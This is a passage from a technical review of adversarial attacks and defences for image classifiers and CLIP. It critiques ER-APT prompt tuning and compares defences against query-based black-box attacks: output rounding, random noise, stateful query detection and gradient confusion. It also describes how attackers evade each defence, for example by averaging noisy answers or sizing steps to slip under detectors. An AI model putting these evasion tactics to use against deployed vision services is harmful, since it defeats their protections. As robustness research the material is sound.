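2. It takes one gradient step on each copy, moving every colour value by epsilon in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result.
3. It keeps the three copies with the highest loss, which serves as the fitness.
4. It makes three mutants by adding noise of up to a tenth of epsilon to the survivors, and three more copies by averaging random pairs of survivors. The population is then back to nine.
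5. It takes a second gradient step on all nine, keeps the best three and trains the prompts on them.

Mutation and crossover happen only once per image, because the attack has two rounds and the second ends with selection. They can also create little variety. Each gradient step is as large as the whole budget, so if the gradient for a colour value has the same sign in both rounds, that value ends within a tenth of epsilon of its limit, wherever it started. The three survivors can differ substantially only in values where the gradient's sign changed between rounds or differed between copies, and these may be a minority at such a small epsilon.

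### Results against FAP

The main baseline is FAP, an earlier method that also trains vectors for both encoders but uses ordinary PGD images. Jia and colleagues compared the two on 11 datasets with 16 training images per class and averaged the results over three runs. In the first four rows of the table, training covered only some of the classes in each dataset. PGD here takes 100 steps, and AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks.

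| Average accuracy on 11 datasets | FAP | ER-APT |
|---|---|---|
| Training classes, unaltered images | 70.52% | 71.76% |
| Training classes, PGD | 38.05% | 41.81% |
| New classes, unaltered images | 49.58% | 53.88% |
| New classes, PGD | 21.86% | 26.29% |
| Training on all classes, PGD | 34.61% | 36.22% |
| Training on all classes, AutoAttack | 37.45% | 40.74% |

ER-APT has the best result in every row, with the largest gains on new classes. On the four datasets that Jia and colleagues timed, training took 1.42 to 1.68 times as long, even though ER-APT uses 18 gradient steps per image instead of two. The increase is modest probably because a graphics processor can handle the nine copies together.

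The AutoAttack figures are doubtful. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail, so accuracy should normally be lower than under PGD, but here it is higher for both methods. ER-APT's accuracy on ImageNet is 42.23% under AutoAttack and 23.77% under PGD, but on Caltech101 it is 27.07% under AutoAttack and 70.53% under PGD. Mislabelled columns can't explain this, because ER-APT's lowest AutoAttack accuracy on any dataset is 19.30%, more than twice its PGD accuracy on the aircraft dataset (8.53%). In Jia and colleagues' results for smaller training sets, ER-APT's accuracies on pictures of food with two, four and eight images per class nearly duplicate those on flowers, which also appears to be an error.

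Prompt tuning also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. When Jia and colleagues tuned the prompts on ImageNet and tested them across all 11 datasets, ER-APT classified 49.39% of these images correctly, compared with 61.91% for CLIP without tuning. Accuracy under PGD rose from 4.26% to about 25.5%.

How these methods compare depends heavily on the setup. With prompts tuned on ImageNet, Jia and colleagues measured 22.90% accuracy under attack for FAP and 0.90% for an older method, APT. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) reports 12.06% and 12.02% for the same two methods. ER-APT may no longer be the strongest option. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 58.42% on ImageNet for its own method and 22.33% for FAP, but doesn't include ER-APT.

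### Evolution or loss weighting?

ER-APT also weights the training loss in a new way. One part of the loss measures errors on ordinary images, and the other measures how much the perturbation changes the model's output. FAP gives them fixed weights of 1.0 and 1.5. ER-APT adjusts the weights after each epoch to favour the part that is falling more slowly. If the first part has dropped to 90% of its previous value and the second hasn't changed, the new weights are about 0.95 and 1.57, a small adjustment.

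In the ablation, removing either the evolved images or the new weighting lowered nearly every measure, but removing the evolved images did much more harm, so the weighting doesn't explain most of the gain. However, the ablation removes the nine starting points, selection, mutation, crossover and training on three images per original all at once, so it doesn't show whether evolution helps or whether several PGD images would do as well.

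Larger populations made little difference to accuracy under attack. With 6, 9, 12 and 15 copies, it was 69.07%, 70.53%, 70.97% and 70.63% on Caltech101, and it stayed between 42.57% and 43.50% on a dataset of pets. Jia and colleagues did not test a population of one. A more informative control would run PGD from nine random starts and train on the best three results, with the same loss weights. CoEvoAttack, which uses almost the same population search for attacks, lacks this control too.

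### Why the theorem gives no guarantee

Jia and colleagues also present a theorem to explain why training on a population should protect against perturbations that it doesn't contain. Suppose the loss changes by at most K times the distance between two perturbations, and the average loss over the population is at most γ. If every allowed perturbation lies within a distance η of some member, the theorem concludes that

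$$L(\delta)\le\gamma+K\eta\qquad\text{for every allowed }\delta$$

The proof requires every member's loss to be at most γ, but the theorem assumes this only of the average. If eight members have a loss of 0 and the ninth has a loss of 0.9, the average is 0.1, but the ninth perturbation causes a loss of 0.9. If losses are never negative, a valid bound for nine members is 9γ + Kη.

The distance η is a bigger problem. An L-infinity budget of ε allows 2^150,528 perturbations that shift every colour value by exactly ε, up or down. Any two of these differ by 2ε in at least one value, so no single member can be closer than ε to both. An η below ε would require at least 2^150,528 members. With nine members, η is at least ε, which is no better than using the unaltered image alone, since every allowed perturbation is already within ε of it.

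Jia and colleagues add that their guarantee is stronger than that of ordinary adversarial training when γ + Kη is below the worst loss in the region. But if the theorem held, γ + Kη would be an upper limit on that loss and so could never be below it.

Even without the theorem, the PGD results suggest that the complete method resists perturbations of up to 1/255 better than FAP does. They don't show that it would withstand larger perturbations or an attack that changes a few pixels to any colour, and none of the tests attacked it with a population search.

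In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack, their genetic algorithm, on an ordinary classifier whose training included adversarial images made on other models. GenAttack reached its target on 95 of 100 images at an epsilon of 0.05. It needed a median of 21,966 queries, about twice as many as on the undefended model. Training on such images may therefore offer little protection against a direct search.

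### Returning less information

The simplest way to hinder a search is to return a label without scores, since most small perturbations leave the label unchanged. Alzantot and colleagues estimate that one early label-only attack needed about 72 times as many queries as GenAttack on an undefended ImageNet model.

Rounding the scores is a milder option. If a service reports probabilities to two decimal places, target-class probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004 both appear as zero, so a targeted search starts with no guidance. A search for any wrong answer is less affected, because the original class usually has a high probability, and drops in it can still show after rounding.

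Hiding confidence scores also prevents users from setting their own threshold or seeing that the model was nearly undecided. A search engine can hide its similarity scores but not the order of its results, and a population search can use that order.

Withholding a model's scores gives limited protection because label-only attacks don't need them. SparseEvo, one such attack, fooled ResNet-50 within about 2,000 queries. Transfer attacks built on open models don't need the target's scores either.

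### Adding noise

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh random noise to every image that the model receives. Two queries on the same image then return slightly different scores. If the attacker changes the image by μu and the defender adds noise of strength ν, the attacker no longer observes the true change in loss but

$$L(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-L(x+\nu v_2)$$

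where v₁ and v₂ are independent noise patterns. The defence works best when ν is large compared with μ, because the noise then hides the effect of the attacker's change. An attacker can respond by making larger changes. When both strengths were 0.01, NES almost always succeeded on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and Qin and colleagues criticize earlier studies for overestimating small noise by ignoring this response. Larger changes have a cost too, since they make the gradient estimate less accurate.

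Other defences add the noise to the scores or inside the network. *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), for instance, studies randomness inside vision transformers. An attacker can weaken all such defences by averaging repeated answers if the noise is independent, because the average of M answers has only 1/√M of the noise. In *Output Randomization* (2021), a white-box attacker overcame noisy outputs by averaging a few samples. Averaging is less useful when queries are limited. With 10,000 queries per ImageNet image, averaging ten answers at a time cut Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1%, but slightly raised NES's failure rate because it had fewer steps left.

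The noise that Qin and colleagues added lowered ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 74.9% to 73.0%. Users may also get different answers when they submit the same borderline image twice.

### Do rankings suffer less?

The harm noise does to a search probably depends more on the size of the score differences than on whether the method estimates gradients or, like many population methods, uses only rankings. Suppose each score has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If two images truly differ by 0.001, a comparison picks the better one only 53% of the time. If they differ by 0.05, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. Evolutionary searches often compare very different images, which is an advantage early on, but the differences shrink as the population converges.

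Selection adds another difficulty, because the highest score among 300 equally good candidates will, on average, be nearly three standard deviations too high. If the search stores that score, a lucky candidate can survive for many generations. Scoring survivors again would correct this but require more queries.

Qin and colleagues' results allow a partial comparison. They attacked ResNet-50 with up to 10,000 queries per image and tuned each attack to the defence:

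| Attack | How it uses the scores | Success without noise | Success with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Estimates gradients | 100% | 75.5% |
| ZO-signSGD | Estimates gradients | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Bandit | Estimates gradients | 98.0% | 46.4% |
| Square Attack | Compares images | 100% | 89.9% |
| SignHunter | Compares images | 97.0% | 68.6% |
| SimBA | Compares images | 71.9% | 38.8% |
| ECO | Compares images | 100% | 46.0% |

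As a group, the comparison-based attacks lost no less effectiveness than the gradient estimators. Square Attack, which makes large changes, lost the least, but ECO lost more than any gradient estimator. None of the seven attacks evolves a population over generations.

Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack, a population-based search, against a defence that drops half of an image's pixels at random and reconstructs them. By averaging 32 queries per candidate, GenAttack succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images at an epsilon of 0.15, with a median of about 188,000 queries. They didn't run a gradient estimator against this defence, so the result doesn't show whether a population-based search works better against it. The defence also halved accuracy on ordinary images, from 80% to 40%, unless the model was retrained.

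Adding noise to the input seems least useful against attacks that change a few pixels completely. Javeri and colleagues tested this defence on a CIFAR-10 classifier against BruSLe, a few-pixel search guided by scores. BruSLe succeeded on 79.8% of images without the noise and 82.9% with it. Noise might be just as ineffective against few-pixel differential evolution, but that remains untested.

### Detecting streams of similar queries

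A defender can also detect an attack from its queries, because a search sends many near-copies of one picture. The detector in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses a neural network to turn each query into a vector, then compares it with earlier ones. *Blacklight* (2020) presents a faster alternative and criticizes the earlier design because the network was so complex to train that its developers used it only on small image datasets. Comparing queries also took so much computation that the detector cleared its history after each alarm, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue.

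Using a population search does little to hide an attack from such detectors. Two candidates in a 16-pixel attack differ in at most 32 of the image's 50,176 pixels, and the search may send 30,000 candidates. The attacker can disguise queries by transforming them, or choose steps just large enough to stay below the similarity threshold. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attacks that adjust their steps this way, and proposes examining the relations among many queries rather than single pairs.

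Detectors can also flag innocent users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are almost identical. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary query in a thousand, a service with ten million queries a day would have 10,000 false alarms daily. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate that show how it trades off against false alarms. The operator must also store past queries, which becomes expensive if the attacker waits a long time between queries. A transfer attack may send only the finished image, leaving no series of queries to detect.

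### Gradient confusion

Gradient confusion, the defence that Javeri and colleagues propose, misleads the search instead of adding noise. It leaves the model unchanged but alters the probabilities that users see. Let f be the gap between the two highest probabilities, which an attacker tries to reduce, and let f̃ be the same gap in the altered probabilities. The defence looks for altered probabilities p̃ that solve

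$$\min_{\tilde p}\;\big\langle\nabla_x f(x),\,\nabla_x\tilde f(x)\big\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|p-\tilde p\|_1\le0.5$$

The first expression is small when the two gradients point in different directions, so changes that seem to help the attacker may not actually help. The program solves an approximate version of this problem, rescales the probabilities to sum to one and keeps the top label the same. On ImageNet it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities before rescaling. Because the defence is deterministic, averaging repeated answers doesn't remove the distortion.

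Relying on rankings does not obviously protect a search from disruption. Javeri and colleagues prove that if the angle between the true and apparent gradients is θ, a comparison between an image and a slightly changed copy is wrong with probability at least θ/π minus a correction for the size of the change. In their traces of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was about 25 to 28 degrees, which corresponds to roughly one wrong comparison in seven. For large changes the correction can exceed θ/π, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound for a population of very different images.

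With 1,000 queries per image on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% and BruSLe's from 79.8% to 38.6%. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, it cut Square Attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but an older defence, AAA, cut it to 26.7%.

The successful Square Attacks on CIFAR-10 took only 11 queries on average. Most of the other 989 queries apparently achieved nothing, perhaps because the false scores trapped the search early. An attacker might do better by restarting many times from new patterns, or by keeping a population of them, but Javeri and colleagues tested neither.

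They tested two adapted attacks on ViT-B/16, with success rates of 24.0% and 30.1%. The ordinary Square Attack reached 33.8%, so both did worse if they used the same L-infinity budget. One averaged ten answers at a time, which is pointless against a deterministic defence. The other reversed direction when progress stalled, and it worked better against AAA, reaching 40.5%. Neither result is strong evidence that gradient confusion would withstand an attack designed for it.

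The top label doesn't change, so accuracy doesn't fall, but the probabilities become much less reliable. The absolute changes in the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.11 for input noise. A change of 0.58 is enough to lower a reported confidence from 90% to 61%. Computing the gradients also adds about 15% to the time per query. Label-only attacks avoid the defence because the labels remain correct, and transfer attacks avoid it because they don't use the probabilities.

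### Tests on multimodal models

Jia and colleagues tested adversarial prompt tuning directly on a multimodal model by attacking the tuned CLIP with PGD. The evidence for the query defences comes mainly from image classifiers. Javeri and colleagues used two convolutional networks and one vision transformer, and Qin and colleagues used only convolutional networks. There appears to be no published test of noise, query detection or gradient confusion on CLIP or a chat assistant against an attack adapted to the defence. The closest case is the defence that shifts CLIP's embeddings to counter master images. Freiberger and colleagues reran their evolutionary search on the defended model, and the attack regained part of its success.

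Gradient confusion would also need changes for these models. It preserves only the top result in a ranking, but image search users care about the whole order, and a chat assistant returns no probabilities to alter. Researchers could easily test the defences directly on CLIP as a classifier. They would run the 16-pixel evolutionary search, Sparse-RS and a label-only attack such as SparseEvo with and without each defence, giving every attacker the same number of queries and full knowledge of how the defence works.
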